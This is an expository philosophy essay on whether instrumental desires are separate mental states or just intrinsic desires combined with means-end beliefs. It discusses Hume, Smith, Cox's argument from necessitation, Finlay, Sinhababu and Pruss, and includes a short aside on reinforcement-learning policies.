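# Instrumental Desires: Separate Mental States, or Intrinsic Desires Plus Means-End Beliefs?

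## What it is to want something as a means

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means. For example, a man who dislikes running may still want to run because he thinks it will keep him healthy. People talk and act as if they had many instrumental desires, and philosophers disagree about what these desires are. The man's desire to run may be a separate mental state produced by his desire for health and his belief about running, or there may be no mental state beyond that desire and that belief.

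David Hume used a chain of questions to distinguish wanting something as a means from wanting it for itself, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If you ask a man why he exercises, he will answer that he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will reply that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because avoiding pain is what Hume called an "ultimate end". The man may also want health because his trade requires it, and care about his trade because it brings in money, which is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thought the questions must end here too, because it is impossible that one thing should always be wanted for the sake of another.

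That argument supports the claim that every chain of wanting ends in something a person wants for itself, but it does not settle what wanting the earlier things consists in. In discussing why people praise useful qualities, Hume remarked that if an end were "totally indifferent to us", we would be just as indifferent to the means. Any account of instrumental desire has to explain why wanting the means normally depends in this way on wanting the end.

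### Ends, means and instances

One desire can be both intrinsic and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. He would still want the child to do well if his sleep were not at stake. Mixed cases are therefore poor tests of what an instrumental desire is. Better tests are merely instrumental desires, in which the person would not want the thing if it did not lead to something else.

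Instrumental desires are also easy to confuse with realizer desires, which are desires for something that would be an instance of what one wants. In the encyclopedia's example, a person woken by a drunken reveller wants to resist the urge to yell. If he holds back so that nobody throws rocks at his window, holding back is a means to keeping the window intact. If he holds back because he wants to be civil and tolerant, holding back is itself civil behaviour rather than a way to bring it about later.

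The difference matters because realizer desires make the problem look easier than it is. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, discusses Donald Davidson's case of a man who wants to turn on the light and flips the switch. For Davidson, flipping the switch and turning on the light are one action under two descriptions, so there is no gap between wanting the end and wanting the means. Finlay objects that this covers only means that are identical with their ends. Putting coins in a vending machine causes it to release a soda but is not the same thing as having one, so there is still a gap between wanting the soda and wanting to put in the coins.

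### A definition that leaves the question open

Some philosophers use "instrumental desire" to mean a desire made up, at least in part, of another desire and a means-end belief, which is a belief that one thing would bring about another or make it more likely. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, points out that this usage prejudges the issue. If the compound view were true by definition, nobody could coherently deny it. Its opponents would use another word for the state they have in mind, and the same dispute would continue over whether people have such states.

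Cox therefore adopts a neutral definition that he finds widespread in the literature, on which a desire is instrumental if another desire and a means-end belief rationally explain it. In his example, Jane wants to exercise because she wants to stay healthy and believes that exercising is a means to that. She therefore has an instrumental desire to exercise, but the definition leaves open whether this is a separate mental state from her desire to stay healthy and her belief about exercise.

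The word "rationally" matters here because a desire and a belief can cause things in a person without making sense of them. In an example Finlay draws from Davidson, they might make someone tremble, but the person would not be trembling for a reason. Similarly, if Jane's worries about her health gave her a craving for cigarettes, her desire for health would help cause the craving, but the craving would not be an instrumental desire. Her desire to exercise is different because exercise is a sensible thing to want, given what she wants and believes.

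Hume's chain continues past health to avoiding pain. Assuming that Jane wants health for its own sake simplifies the case and doesn't affect the dispute.

### Desires that are asleep, weak or outvoted

A desire is occurrent while it is playing some part in a person's thought, feeling or action, and standing while it is not. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real, and that a so-called standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that standing desires figure in good explanations. For example, a new tin of tea catches Nora's eye because she already had an inactive desire to know what tea is available to her. Jane may lace up her shoes without thinking about her health, but her desire for health may still be occurrent, influencing what she does without her noticing.

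Wanting to exercise also doesn't imply that Jane will do it. The desires at issue are what philosophers call *pro tanto*, meaning that they count for something but can be outweighed. Jane may want to exercise tonight but want even more to stay on the sofa. On the usual account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stronger of two desires is the one she is disposed to act on when all else is equal and she believes she could satisfy either one, by different actions, but not both.

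In a rational person, the strength of an instrumental desire rises with the strength of the intrinsic desire behind it and with how useful the means appears to be. The simplest way to calculate it is to multiply the two. Suppose Jane's desire for health has strength 10, and she thinks exercise would raise her chance of staying healthy from 0.6 to 0.8. Her desire to exercise then has strength 10 × 0.2 = 2. If that desire is just her desire for health plus her belief about exercise, its strength should follow from theirs. If it were a separate state, it would have its own strength, which ought to match the calculation but could differ from it.

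### Causing and constituting

Much of the dispute is about whether Jane's other attitudes cause her desire to exercise or constitute it. Some things constitute another when together they make it up. In poker, three queens and two fives constitute a full house. The full house is not a separate thing that the cards produce, and a player who discards a five no longer has a full house. The cards must also be related in the right way, by being in one player's hand. Similarly, a person might want health and believe that exercise promotes it without connecting the two, so those who favour constitution add that the desire and the belief must be suitably related.

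A cause, by contrast, is distinct from its effect. Often the effect can outlast the cause, as a burn outlasts contact with the stove. But some effects continue only while their causes do, as in Cox's example of a light that stays on only as long as its switch does. So if Jane's desire to exercise vanished the moment she stopped believing that exercise promotes health, that alone would not show that the belief had been part of the desire. Cox regards whether the belief is a part or a cause of the desire as an empirical question. A sufficiently advanced cognitive science could find out which states in a person function as the desire for health, the belief about exercise and the desire to exercise, and whether the last is distinct from the other two.

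### How theories of desire bear on the matter

A philosopher's general theory of desire makes some of the answers look more natural than others. The most widely held theories are action-based. In the crudest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that a woman who stutters desires to stutter, so defenders usually add belief to the definition. To desire something is then to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this version, desiring an end already includes a disposition to take what one believes are the means to it. If Jane wants to be healthy and thinks exercise will keep her healthy, she is already disposed to exercise, and it is fair to ask what a further desire to exercise would add.

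Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory instead holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that he ties to the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. Desire usually leads to action, but this is not part of its nature. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, likewise treat intrinsic desires as brain states that commonly, but only contingently, cause impulses to act. On this view, even if Jane feels pulled towards the gym, she does not desire exercise in the sense that she desires health unless the thought of exercise itself drives learning in her.

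Functionalists identify a desire with an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles typical of desire, such as moving a person to act, making the prospect pleasant and drawing attention to it. This leaves the dispute open, because either a single new state or a desire and a belief working together might play the role of wanting to exercise. For that reason, Cox frames the question in functionalist terms.

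Interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a creature has whatever beliefs and desires make good rational sense of its behaviour as a whole, so they do not look for an inner component. If an interpreter already credits Jane with wanting health and believing that exercise promotes it, the interpreter should normally credit her with wanting to exercise as well. On this view, there is much less point in asking how many separate states she has.

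### The rival answers

In this report, the "base" of an instrumental desire is the desire and the means-end belief that explain it. The base of Jane's desire to exercise is her desire for health and her belief that exercise brings it.

On the reductive view, Jane wants to exercise, and this desire is just the parts of her base, suitably related. The best-known defender of this view is Michael Smith, in his half of Smith and Harcourt's *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004). On the eliminative view, Jane has no desire to exercise. She has a desire for health, a belief about exercise and perhaps an intention to go to the gym, and "Jane wants to exercise" is a loose way of reporting them. On the separate-state view, the base normally causes a further state, the desire to exercise, which can exist without the base. If Jane stopped believing that exercise did her any good but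 still wanted to exercise, though not for its own sake, she would have a stray instrumental desire, meaning one that persists after part of its base has gone.

Reductive and eliminative theorists can agree completely about what is in Jane's head and differ only over whether any of it should be called a desire to exercise. Evidence of a further mental state could count against both theories, but evidence about her inner states could hardly decide between them. That choice depends more on what a theory of desire is for. *Theorizing about desire* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, illustrates this with a man who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. Intuitively, he desires to eat it. According to the post, a theory of which desires matter normatively should not count him as having that desire, but either description can explain what he does. If anything, his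 desire for a pleasant taste and his mistaken belief better explain why he will stop eating once he finds out. The post is mainly about normative questions, and it leans towards counting only desires for ultimate ends.

The same options turn up when philosophers ask what moves people to act. Thomas Nagel found it puzzling that thirst can make someone put a coin in a slot. Finlay lists three simple explanations. The desire for the soda, combined with the belief about the machine, might move the person directly. It might first produce a separate desire to insert the coin, which then moves the person. Or the person might already have had a general desire to take the means to his ends. Finlay's own view is a stronger version of the direct explanation. He holds that being moved towards what one believes to be the means is part of what it is to desire the end. If he is right, a separate desire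 isn't needed to carry motivation from the end to the means, though people may still form such desires.

### Policies

Jane has a desire for health and a belief about exercise, and she could state both. Some artificial systems take effective means to an outcome, although it is far from clear that they contain any such desire or belief. Many of them are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on how well it does. The agent's policy is a rule, often a trained network, that takes a situation as input and gives an action as output. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines it as the function from states to actions or, more generally, to the probabilities of actions. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent at time *t* has an internal state *z*ₜ, and its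 policy π selects the action *a*ₜ = π(*z*ₜ). The environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the cycle repeats.

That definition doesn't specify how the rule selects an action in a given situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates model-based methods, in which the system learns a model of its environment and then uses it, from model-free methods, which learn a policy from experience without explicitly modelling the environment. Some model-free methods define the policy indirectly, through estimates of expected reward. Others write it as a function with adjustable parameters and tune them to increase the reward.

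Suppose that designers reward a robot for getting into a room behind a locked door, and that after many trials it reliably fetches the key first. If the robot plans, something in it represents being in the room and something links the key to the door. These look like a base for its wanting the key. If it runs on a bare policy, the situation "door locked, no key" may simply produce a step towards the key, because such steps led to reward in training. The training method alone does not show that the robot lacks a plan, since a network trained without an explicit model may still have learned to work out means internally. But if a policy really does not work out means, the exercise case gives little guidance. A reductive theorist has no obvious base to identify with the robot's wanting the key. A separate-state theorist could allow that the robot is in some state of wanting the key, but by the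 neutral definition that state is an instrumental desire only if another desire and a means-end belief rationally explain it, and a history of rewards is neither a desire nor a belief. Theorists who tie belief and desire to patterns of behaviour can attribute these states more readily. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) notes that on some such theories even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs.

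## The view that there is no further state, and the argument from rational necessity

Philosophers who deny that Jane's desire to exercise is a further mental state give different accounts of it. Michael Smith accepts that the desire exists and identifies it with its base. In his half of Smith and Harcourt, he writes that an instrumental desire is "just the complex state" of having the intrinsic desire and the means-end belief "standing in a suitable relation", and that it is "nothing over and above" them. Cox distinguishes this from the weaker claim that the base is only part of the instrumental desire. On the weaker claim, Jane could not want to exercise without wanting health and believing that exercise promotes it, but her desire might also include something else, such as a readiness to be cheered by the thought of a run.

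Smith's complex contains an intrinsic desire, so for any chain of means it must include the intrinsic desire that starts the chain. If Jane wants running shoes so that she can exercise, her desire for the shoes consists of her desire for health, her belief that exercise promotes health, and her belief that shoes would help her exercise. However long the chain is, the complex contains only one desire, and its other parts are beliefs.

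Arpaly and Schroeder (2014) put the point more loosely, writing that instrumental desires "do not appear to have interesting lives of their own" and are "mere manifestations" of a person's intrinsic desires and beliefs. A manifestation can be an effect, as a rash is an effect of measles, so this wording doesn't commit them to Smith's claim that the desire and the belief compose the instrumental desire. Their point seems to be that once we know Jane's intrinsic desires and her beliefs, we have nothing more of interest to learn about her desire to exercise. Their theory of desire also gives them a reason to distinguish instrumental desires from intrinsic ones. According to a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that to desire something is for it to be the object of the brain's reward system. If that is true of Jane's health but not of her exercise, then her attitude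 to exercise is different in kind from her desire for health, even if it reliably gets her to the gym.

In *Humean Nature* (2017), Neil Sinhababu goes further and argues that combinations of intrinsic desires with means-end beliefs "shouldn't be counted as desires". David Chan holds the same view. Sinhababu and Smith could agree on every mental state Jane has and still disagree about whether to call the combination a desire.

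Sinhababu's theory of reasoning fits awkwardly with this denial. His summary of the book, *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018), states that reasoning creates a desire for a means when it combines a desire for an end with a belief that the means would make the end more probable, and eliminates the desire for the means when it eliminates such a combination. "Creates" suggests that something new comes into existence, and King (2018) reads it that way in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*. King writes that two mental states might click together like puzzle pieces and keep their identities, produce a third state as parents produce offspring, or disappear into a new state as ingredients disappear into a cake. King thinks that Sinhababu clearly holds the offspring model. That would make him a separate-state theorist about the desires that reasoning produces, whereas Smith's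 complex looks more like two puzzle pieces. Sinhababu could reply that reasoning creates only the combination, but by his own 2017 account the combination is not a desire.

### What the suitable relation is for

Smith needs the words "standing in a suitable relation" because people can have a desire and a relevant belief without putting them together. Sinhababu gives the example of wanting to reach a train station and knowing that a particular bus goes there. If he does not attend to this fact in time, he won't be motivated to board, even though he has both the desire and the belief.

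On Smith's qualified view, the man at the bus stop already has the desire and the belief needed for wanting to board the bus, and he starts to want to board when he combines them. One could say instead that he had a standing desire to board all along. But if having the desire and the belief were always enough, people would want every means they had beliefs about, including means whose relevance would take them hours to work out, and Smith's qualification avoids this result.

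It is harder to say what the relation is, but the belief must be about how to get the very thing the person desires, and the two states must be connected in the person's thinking. It isn't enough for the desire and the belief to affect each other, since a worry about health might give Jane a craving for cigarettes. A fit in content isn't enough either, because the contents already fit in the case of the bus.

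Sinhababu proposes that attention connects a desire and a means-end belief. A desire disposes a person to attend to things he associates with its object, and more strongly when the desire or the association is stronger. Someone who wants a drink of water notices taps and glasses, and this brings his belief about the tap to bear on his desire. King replies with a comparison to magnets. If we say that two magnets snap together whenever they get close enough, we have explained when they attract but not why. Similarly, Sinhababu's account may explain when a desire and a belief combine without explaining why this desire and this belief lead to wanting that particular means. King presents this as a gap in the theory rather than a refutation.

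The relation also seems to come in degrees. By the earlier calculation, Jane's desire to exercise should have strength 2. Suppose she is sluggish this week and wants to exercise only with strength 0.5, although she cares about health and believes in exercise as much as ever. A separate-state theorist can say that the further desire is weaker than it should be. A reductive theorist has to say either that the two parts are less well connected than usual, or that Jane's desire still has strength 2 but is having less effect than usual. Neither answer is absurd, but the first relies heavily on the suitable relation to explain the difference in strength.

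### Thirst and the coin slot

Even if we knew what connects a desire to a belief, we might still wonder why the pair should move anyone towards the means. Nagel raises this puzzle with the example of a thirsty person putting a coin in a vending machine. Thirst alone doesn't make people do this, because they also have to understand money and vending machines. In a passage that Finlay quotes, Nagel argues that adding this understanding still doesn't explain how it combines with thirst to make someone act. This matters for the reductive view because wanting to do something normally involves some pull towards doing it. If Jane's desire for health and her belief about exercise could not by themselves pull her towards exercise, it would be hard to maintain that they are her desire to exercise.

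Nagel and Christine Korsgaard think that a description of the brain mechanism leaves out the fact that it makes sense to pursue the means. Korsgaard imagines a being who can work out the means to her ends but is not motivated by what she discovers. We can also imagine a creature whose thirst, together with its beliefs about the machine, drives it to do things that it thinks will prevent it from getting a drink. There could be a mechanism behind that behaviour too, but citing it would not make the behaviour rational. Nagel infers that a mechanism is not what makes sense of our own behaviour either. He and Korsgaard favour the view that rational people can be moved to take the means by recognising that they have a reason to do so. Jane's base would then be missing her recognition that she has a reason to exercise.

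Donald Davidson and Smith tried to answer this by saying that the reason that moves someone is a desire together with a belief. Finlay thinks this misses the point, because a reason in favour of exercise is a consideration, such as the fact that exercise promotes health, and not a state of Jane's mind. He accepts that a theory based on desire should allow for the fact that such considerations can move rational people.

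Finlay's own answer starts from an assumption that he thinks Nagel and Korsgaard share, which is that desiring an end essentially involves some motivation towards it. He then asks what the person is motivated to do. It can't always be the thing desired, because many desires are not for actions. A father who wants his children to be happy wants something that is not an action of his. He may not even want to be the one who makes them happy, because he would be just as satisfied if they managed it themselves. So Finlay concludes that motivation towards an end must be motivation towards making it so. But to believe that something is a means to an end is to believe that doing it is a way of making the end so, or at least of helping to. Motivation towards the end is therefore already motivation towards what the person believes to be the means, and practical reason isn't needed to connect the two.

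Finlay argues that there appears to be a gap because of how Nagel describes the action. Asked what he is doing, the thirsty man would probably say that he is getting a drink. He is also pushing small metal discs through a slot, and described that way, his action seems to have little to do with thirst. But he is not motivated to do it under that description. Finlay also rejects the idea that a desire moves us toward its own object unaided and needs help only when beliefs are involved. Even swallowing because one wants to drink depends on believing that there is liquid in one's mouth.

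The account would be implausible if being motivated always required visible behavior. Finlay's example is Jason, who desires his brother's wife, Libby, but never makes a pass at her or lets anyone know. His motivation consists in mental activity. He may briefly count the distance from Libby as a reason to turn down a job abroad, then recoil from the thought. In other cases the activity may be deliberating, forming an intention or just looking for a way to get what one wants.

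If Finlay is right, the base can move Jane towards exercise by itself. That removes an obstacle to the reductive view, but Finlay does not conclude that she has a complex desire to exercise. He holds that a desire for an end can motivate someone to take the means "without any need for a desire for the means", which makes his view closer to Sinhababu's than to Smith's. Arpaly and Schroeder cannot use his answer, because they think desires lead to action only contingently, which is the sort of explanation Nagel found unsatisfying.

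### Whether Finlay leaves room for failure

It seems possible to want an end without wanting the means, so an account that makes motivation towards the means part of desiring the end may wrongly rule this out. Finlay can easily explain why some people don't take the means. In his example, he wants a soda, but his only coins are commemorative quarters that he prizes. He keeps the quarters, and his desire for the soda may survive only as "keeping an eye out" for some other way to get one. He is still motivated to get the soda, but his desire to keep the quarters stops him from spending them on it.

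The man at the bus stop is a harder case. He wants to reach the station and believes the bus goes there, but he feels no pull towards it because the belief does not come to mind. Finlay can say that the man's desire shows itself elsewhere, perhaps in looking for a taxi. But then desiring an end includes only motivation guided by whichever beliefs are active at the time, rather than motivation towards everything one believes to be a means. Finlay has explained why no additional source of motivation is needed once a belief is guiding a desire, but we still have to say when a belief is guiding a desire, which is the question Smith's "suitable relation" left open.

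Korsgaard's imagined being is different again, because she has the means clearly in mind. Suppose a woman says that she wants to recover from an illness. She is thinking about how calling her doctor would help and has nothing against calling, but she feels no inclination to call or to do anything else about her illness. Many philosophers would say that she wants to recover and is being irrational. Finlay has to say that she does not want to recover at the moment, although she may be disposed to want it at other times. This position is consistent, and it fits some cases in which people say they want something but do nothing to get it. But it implies that no one can really want something while feeling no inclination to take the obvious means to it, and that failing seems familiar.

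Finlay accepts that his account has no place for a norm of reason requiring people to pursue the means to what they want. In a companion paper, *Against All Reason*, he argues that we would have to be able to reasonably expect people to follow such a norm, and that they would also have to be able to break it. He finds that no version meets both conditions. So he can't treat the woman's indifference as a breach of that norm. Anyone who thinks it is one has a reason to reject his claim that desire by its nature extends to the means.

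### Does Smith think that reason produces a desire for the means?

In a footnote, Finlay lists Smith alongside Nagel and Korsgaard, and expects this to surprise readers because Smith is well known for defending the role of desire in motivation. On Finlay's reading, Smith holds that a desire for the means moves people to take them, and that practical reason, rather than the desire for the end, generates this desire. This sounds like the view that instrumental desires are separate mental states.

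The idea that practical reason produces instrumental desires doesn't match what Smith says an instrumental desire is. If Jane's desire to exercise is "nothing over and above" her desire for health and her belief about exercise, there is no additional desire for practical reason to produce. In the same half of Smith and Harcourt, Smith describes instrumental rationality as a requirement that a person's intrinsic desires and means-end beliefs cohere, and says that this requirement has no special connection with reasoning.

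Finlay was citing another work from the same year, Smith's *Humean Rationality* (2004). There Smith argues that we understand what makes a set of psychological states coherent without having to know what reasons there are, and he thinks this understanding is enough to explain what justifies beliefs and desires. The two papers are compatible if Jane's rationality only brings her desire and her belief together. One could then say that her rationality generated her desire to exercise, but it would have added only a relation between two states she already had. Finlay would be right that, for Smith, wanting the end is not enough by itself, but his wording could wrongly suggest that Smith believes in a further state.

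Sinhababu also describes Smith as letting reason produce new desires, but in a different kind of case. On Smith's view, believing that an action is right can lead a rational person to acquire a desire to do it, even if no earlier desire favoured it. Someone could accept this about moral beliefs and still hold that wanting the means is not a further state beyond desiring the end and having the means-end belief.

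### The argument from necessitation

Smith's stated argument for the reductive view is that instrumental desires disappear as soon as part of their base does. According to Cox, however, many philosophers think that the best argument is a different one, which he calls the argument from necessitation. Its first premise is that, necessarily, if Jane wants to keep her health, thinks exercise is a means to this and is fully rational, she wants to exercise. With *H* for her desire for health, *B* for her belief about exercise, *R* for her being fully rational and *W* for her wanting to exercise, it reads:

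□((*H* ∧ *B* ∧ *R*) → *W*)

The box means "necessarily". The premise allows that Jane might have *H* and *B* without wanting to exercise at all, since she might be less than fully rational. If she is fully rational, it requires only that she want to exercise to some degree, so she may still prefer to stay on the sofa.

The second premise is that constitution best explains this necessity. If two things are wholly separate, we normally expect that one could exist without the other, so a necessary connection between them calls for an explanation. When a poker player necessarily has a full house given that she has three queens and two fives, the explanation is that those cards are the full house. Cox considers three explanations of this general kind for Jane:

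- *H*, *B* and *R* together make up *W*.
- *W* is part of what makes up the combination of *H*, *B* and *R*.
- Some other thing makes up the whole of *W* and is also part of what makes up the combination.

The top explanation looks best at first sight. It is hard to see how wanting to exercise could be part of wanting health, of believing something about exercise or of being rational, and Cox sees no candidate for the other thing that the last explanation requires. So Jane's desire to exercise seems to consist of her desire for health, her belief about exercise and her rationality. The argument doesn't depend on the details of her case, so if it works for her, it works for instrumental desires in general.

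### Two meanings of "rational"

Cox adapts his objection from Amy Kind, who in 2003 criticised a similar argument by Sydney Shoemaker about self-knowledge. Shoemaker held that when a rational person believes that it is about to rain, her belief that she has this belief is nothing more than the belief about rain together with a certain amount of rationality, intelligence and conceptual ability. The objection is that "rational" has two meanings, and the argument seems to work only if we switch between them. Cox says that philosophers who study introspection have generally appreciated this point, but those who write about instrumental desire have not.

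Calling Jane fully rational may mean that she conforms to all the principles of rationality. One of these principles plausibly requires people to want what they believe to be the means to what they want. If so, the first premise is true. But given that Jane wants health and believes that exercise promotes it, wanting to exercise is part of conforming to these principles, and so helps constitute her rationality. Her rationality can't also help constitute her wanting to exercise, because constitution doesn't run in both directions. So her wanting to exercise helps explain her rationality, which is the reverse of the explanation that looked best.

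Cox compares this to paying tax. If the law requires you to pay by the end of the financial year, then at the end of the year you fully conform to the law only if you have paid. Your paying is part of your conforming, not the other way around. To extend the example, suppose Jane has earned enough to owe tax. Necessarily, if she has earned that much and fully conforms to the tax law, she has paid. It doesn't follow that her payment consists of her earnings and her obedience. Earning the money and paying the tax are separate events, and the necessity comes entirely from what the law requires. Similarly, someone who thinks that Jane's desire to exercise is a separate state can agree that she must have it to count as fully rational.

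Rationality may not make this demand. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, denies that there is any genuine requirement to take the necessary means to ends that one merely happens to desire. But the premise is about wanting the means, and a requirement to want exercise at least slightly is much easier to accept than a requirement to exercise. A better reason for doubt is that Jane might never have connected her belief about exercise with her desire for health. If failing to make a connection is not always irrational, the premise needs a further condition, such as that she has the connection in mind. Adding this condition would not help the argument, because Cox's point about conforming would still apply.

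Alternatively, to call Jane rational may mean that she is disposed to conform to the principles of rationality and that nothing prevents her from doing so. Shoemaker seems to have meant this, because he compared a person's rationality to the dryness of the powder in a bomb. Being disposed to conform doesn't consist even partly in wanting to exercise, so the explanation no longer runs backwards. But Cox argues that the first premise is now false. Even when a disposition is triggered and nothing blocks it, it doesn't follow with the strict necessity the argument needs that the disposition will show itself. At most, this follows given the laws of nature, as dry powder explodes when lit. That kind of necessity is no evidence of constitution, because it is the kind that holds between causes and their effects.

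Some people will think that Cox gives up the first premise too quickly. If nothing interfered and Jane still did not come to want exercise, perhaps she was not really disposed to conform. Suppose that a disposition must show itself when something triggers it and nothing interferes. Then, necessarily, if the powder is disposed to explode when lit, someone lights it and nothing interferes, it explodes. The explosion is still an effect of lighting the powder, not something composed of the powder's disposition and the flame. So even if this reply saves the first premise, it leaves the second without support.

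Cox also considers adding that Jane's disposition does show itself. That secures the necessity, but in this case the disposition's showing itself partly consists in Jane's coming to want exercise, so the order of explanation is again reversed. He suspects that Smith's phrase "in a suitable relation" hides the same difficulty. If a desire and a belief are suitably related when they trigger Jane's rational disposition, they don't guarantee that she wants to exercise. If they are suitably related only when the disposition has shown itself, her wanting to exercise is already part of the relation, so it can't consist in the desire and belief being related in that way.

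### What a defender can say

Smith lists the parts of an instrumental desire as the intrinsic desire, the means-end belief and the relation between them. He does not include being rational. So a defender can accept that Jane's wanting to exercise is part of her conforming to the principles of rationality and still hold that this want consists of her intrinsic desire and means-end belief, suitably related. Similarly, in the tax case, paying is part of obeying the law, and paying may itself consist in transferring some money. Cox does not dispute this, since he objects only to the argument, not to its conclusion. He defends a version of the conclusion himself, as an empirical hypothesis about how people's minds work.

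Cox set aside one explanation of the necessity because nothing seemed to fill the role it requires, but Smith's remarks about coherence suggest something that could. If instrumental rationality is a matter of intrinsic desires and means-end beliefs fitting together, then part of what makes Jane rational is that her desire for health and her belief about exercise are suitably related. On the reductive view, that desire and belief, so related, are her desire to exercise. Her wanting to exercise would then be part of her having the base and being rational, and the necessity would follow. This answers Cox's complaint, but only someone who already thinks that the related desire and belief are a desire to exercise will accept it. A separate-state theorist will say that a fully rational Jane has a further desire as well, and that the necessity holds because rationality requires her to have it. Since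 each side can explain the necessity, it gives us no reason to prefer either.

A more promising reply leaves out rationality and describes the suitable relation by its effect. Suppose Jane's desire and belief are suitably related when the belief guides the desire, so that wanting health moves her towards exercise. Cox would say that the disposition has then been manifested, and would object that its manifestation partly consists in coming to want exercise. But the defender has described what happens without mentioning a desire to exercise. The description is circular only if being moved towards exercise for the sake of health requires a separate desire to exercise, which is the point in dispute.

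This reply makes the reductive view depend on a theory of desire on which being moved towards something in this way is enough for wanting it. Smith could accept that theory, but Arpaly and Schroeder could not, because they do not think being moved towards something is what makes an attitude a desire. Finlay would accept that Jane's desire for health moves her towards exercise, but would add that we then need not credit her with a desire to exercise.

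## Whether a separate desire for the means would do any work

If Jane's desire for health can move her towards exercise by itself, a further desire to exercise seems to serve no purpose. Opponents of the separate-state view argue that we don't need such a desire to explain what Jane does, that it would duplicate dispositions she already has, and that it would make her want the means too much.

### Explaining what people do

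In the blog post *Instrumental desire*, Pruss (2010) passes on an argument from the philosopher Mark Murphy. Desires explain actions, but when Jane goes for a run, her desire for health and her belief that running promotes it already explain why she went, so we needn't suppose that she also desired to run. Pruss concludes that either the eliminative view or the reductive view is right, but he doesn't choose between them.

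Hume held a similar view of greed, which he called the love of gain. He thought that people who reflect even slightly will see that they satisfy their greed better by restraining it, and that greed must then change its direction. Finlay points out that Hume treats greed itself as enough to motivate the restraint and doesn't add a desire for restraint. Finlay also mentions the platitude that people can be motivated to do things they don't desire to do. For example, someone on the way to the dentist might well say that she doesn't want to go.

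In the comments on Pruss's post, Heath White offers a counterexample. He believes that pleasure is good and that ice cream would give him some, but he isn't eating ice cream, and this needs explaining. Pruss replies that the example works only if White wants pleasure, rather than just thinking it good, and has no motivation to eat ice cream. He could be motivated to eat ice cream without eating any. If he wants pleasure and is doing something else, he presumably has a reason to do the other thing. White accepts that his example fails because it confuses doing something with being motivated to do it.

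A better objection is that a good explanation can leave out some of the causes. "The lamp came on because she pressed the switch" is a good explanation, and it is no evidence against an electric current. In a passage that Finlay quotes, Davidson suggested that a desired end may explain an action only if the person also desires what he believes to be the means. On Finlay's reading, Davidson thinks we can adequately explain an action by citing the end, though we then assume that the person came to want the means. So we may be able to explain Jane's run by mentioning only her health, even if her desire for health led her to run by giving her a desire to run.

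Murphy's argument then rests only on simplicity. It is sensible not to suppose that Jane has a further state without a reason to, but that is just a default. It would no longer hold if a further state could explain something about her that her desire for health and her belief about exercise could not.

### Two sources for one disposition

Cox argues that a separate desire to exercise would add nothing to Jane's dispositions to act. He adopts a functionalist view, on which the typical effects of desires and means-end beliefs let us predict that a rational person who wants health and believes that exercise promotes it will be disposed to act as if she wanted to exercise. If a separate desire to exercise also gave her that disposition, the disposition would be overdetermined, meaning that it would have two sources, each sufficient on its own. Cox concludes that the separate desire would be "motivationally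 redundant", and he counts avoiding this redundancy as an advantage of the reductive view.

Separate-state theorists don't have to think that Jane's base and her desire to exercise act independently, as the two stones do. They can say that the base produces the desire, which then moves her. If one domino knocks over a second and the second knocks over a third, the third's fall has only one source, even though pushing the first was enough to cause it. Similarly, Jane's desire to wave moves her arm through signals from her brain to her muscles. Those signals aren't redundant just because her desire had already disposed her to wave.

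Cox could reply that the base guarantees the disposition whether or not there is a further state. But the typical role of a desire specifies what it leads to in a rational person, not how. Suppose that Jane's base can move her to exercise only through a desire to exercise, and that something removes this desire. She would still want health and believe that exercise promotes it, but she would no longer feel moved to exercise. Cox could say that she was now less than fully rational, and a separate-state theorist could agree. The further desire is redundant only if the base can lead to action without it.

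Finlay holds that wanting an end already includes motivation towards the means. This is a claim about what wanting an end consists in, and it doesn't specify how many internal states produce that motivation. Finlay himself leaves the details of psychological structure to cognitive scientists. By Cox's own account, which states play which roles in a person is an empirical question. The redundancy argument assumes a particular answer, so it can't be used to settle the question.

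### Whether a further desire adds strength

Pruss argues that a perfectly rational person has no separate desires for means, because they would make her motivation too strong. Suppose that she wants an end with strength *d*ᴇ and knows for certain that some means is both necessary and sufficient for it. She will be motivated to take the means with a strength of at least *d*ᴇ. Pruss thinks that a separate desire for the means, with strength *d*ᴍ, would surely add to this motivation, perhaps bringing it to *d*ᴇ + *d*ᴍ. She would then be more strongly motivated to take the means than her desire for the end warrants, which is irrational.

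He gives two reasons for extending this conclusion to the rest of us. First, a basic kind of desire that was never rational would be odd. Second, the desire for the end and the knowledge of the means already account for all merely instrumental motivation, so anything a separate desire added would go beyond it.

An example with a less certain means shows how adding a separate desire could distort a choice. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu (2011) also multiplies a desire's strength by the expected change in probability, and adds up the results for all the desires that bear on an action. Suppose Jane has a desire of strength 10 to see a friend in another city. She thinks she has a 0.8 chance of seeing him if she takes the evening train and no chance otherwise. Her motivation to take the train should be 10 × 0.8 = 8. She could instead spend the evening playing the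 piano, which she wants for its own sake with strength 12 and can certainly do, so she should stay at home. But if she also has a separate desire of strength 8 to take the train, and this adds to her existing motivation, the total is 16 and she takes the train.

The problem gets worse if the means has a means of its own. Suppose Jane can't board without a ticket, and buying one is certain to get her onto the train. Her desire to see her friend gives her a motivation of 8 to buy the ticket, her separate desire to take the train adds another 8, and a separate desire for the ticket adds 8 more.

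| Option | Correct strength | Strength if every separate desire adds |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the ticket | 8 | 24 |
| Taking the train | 8 | 16 |
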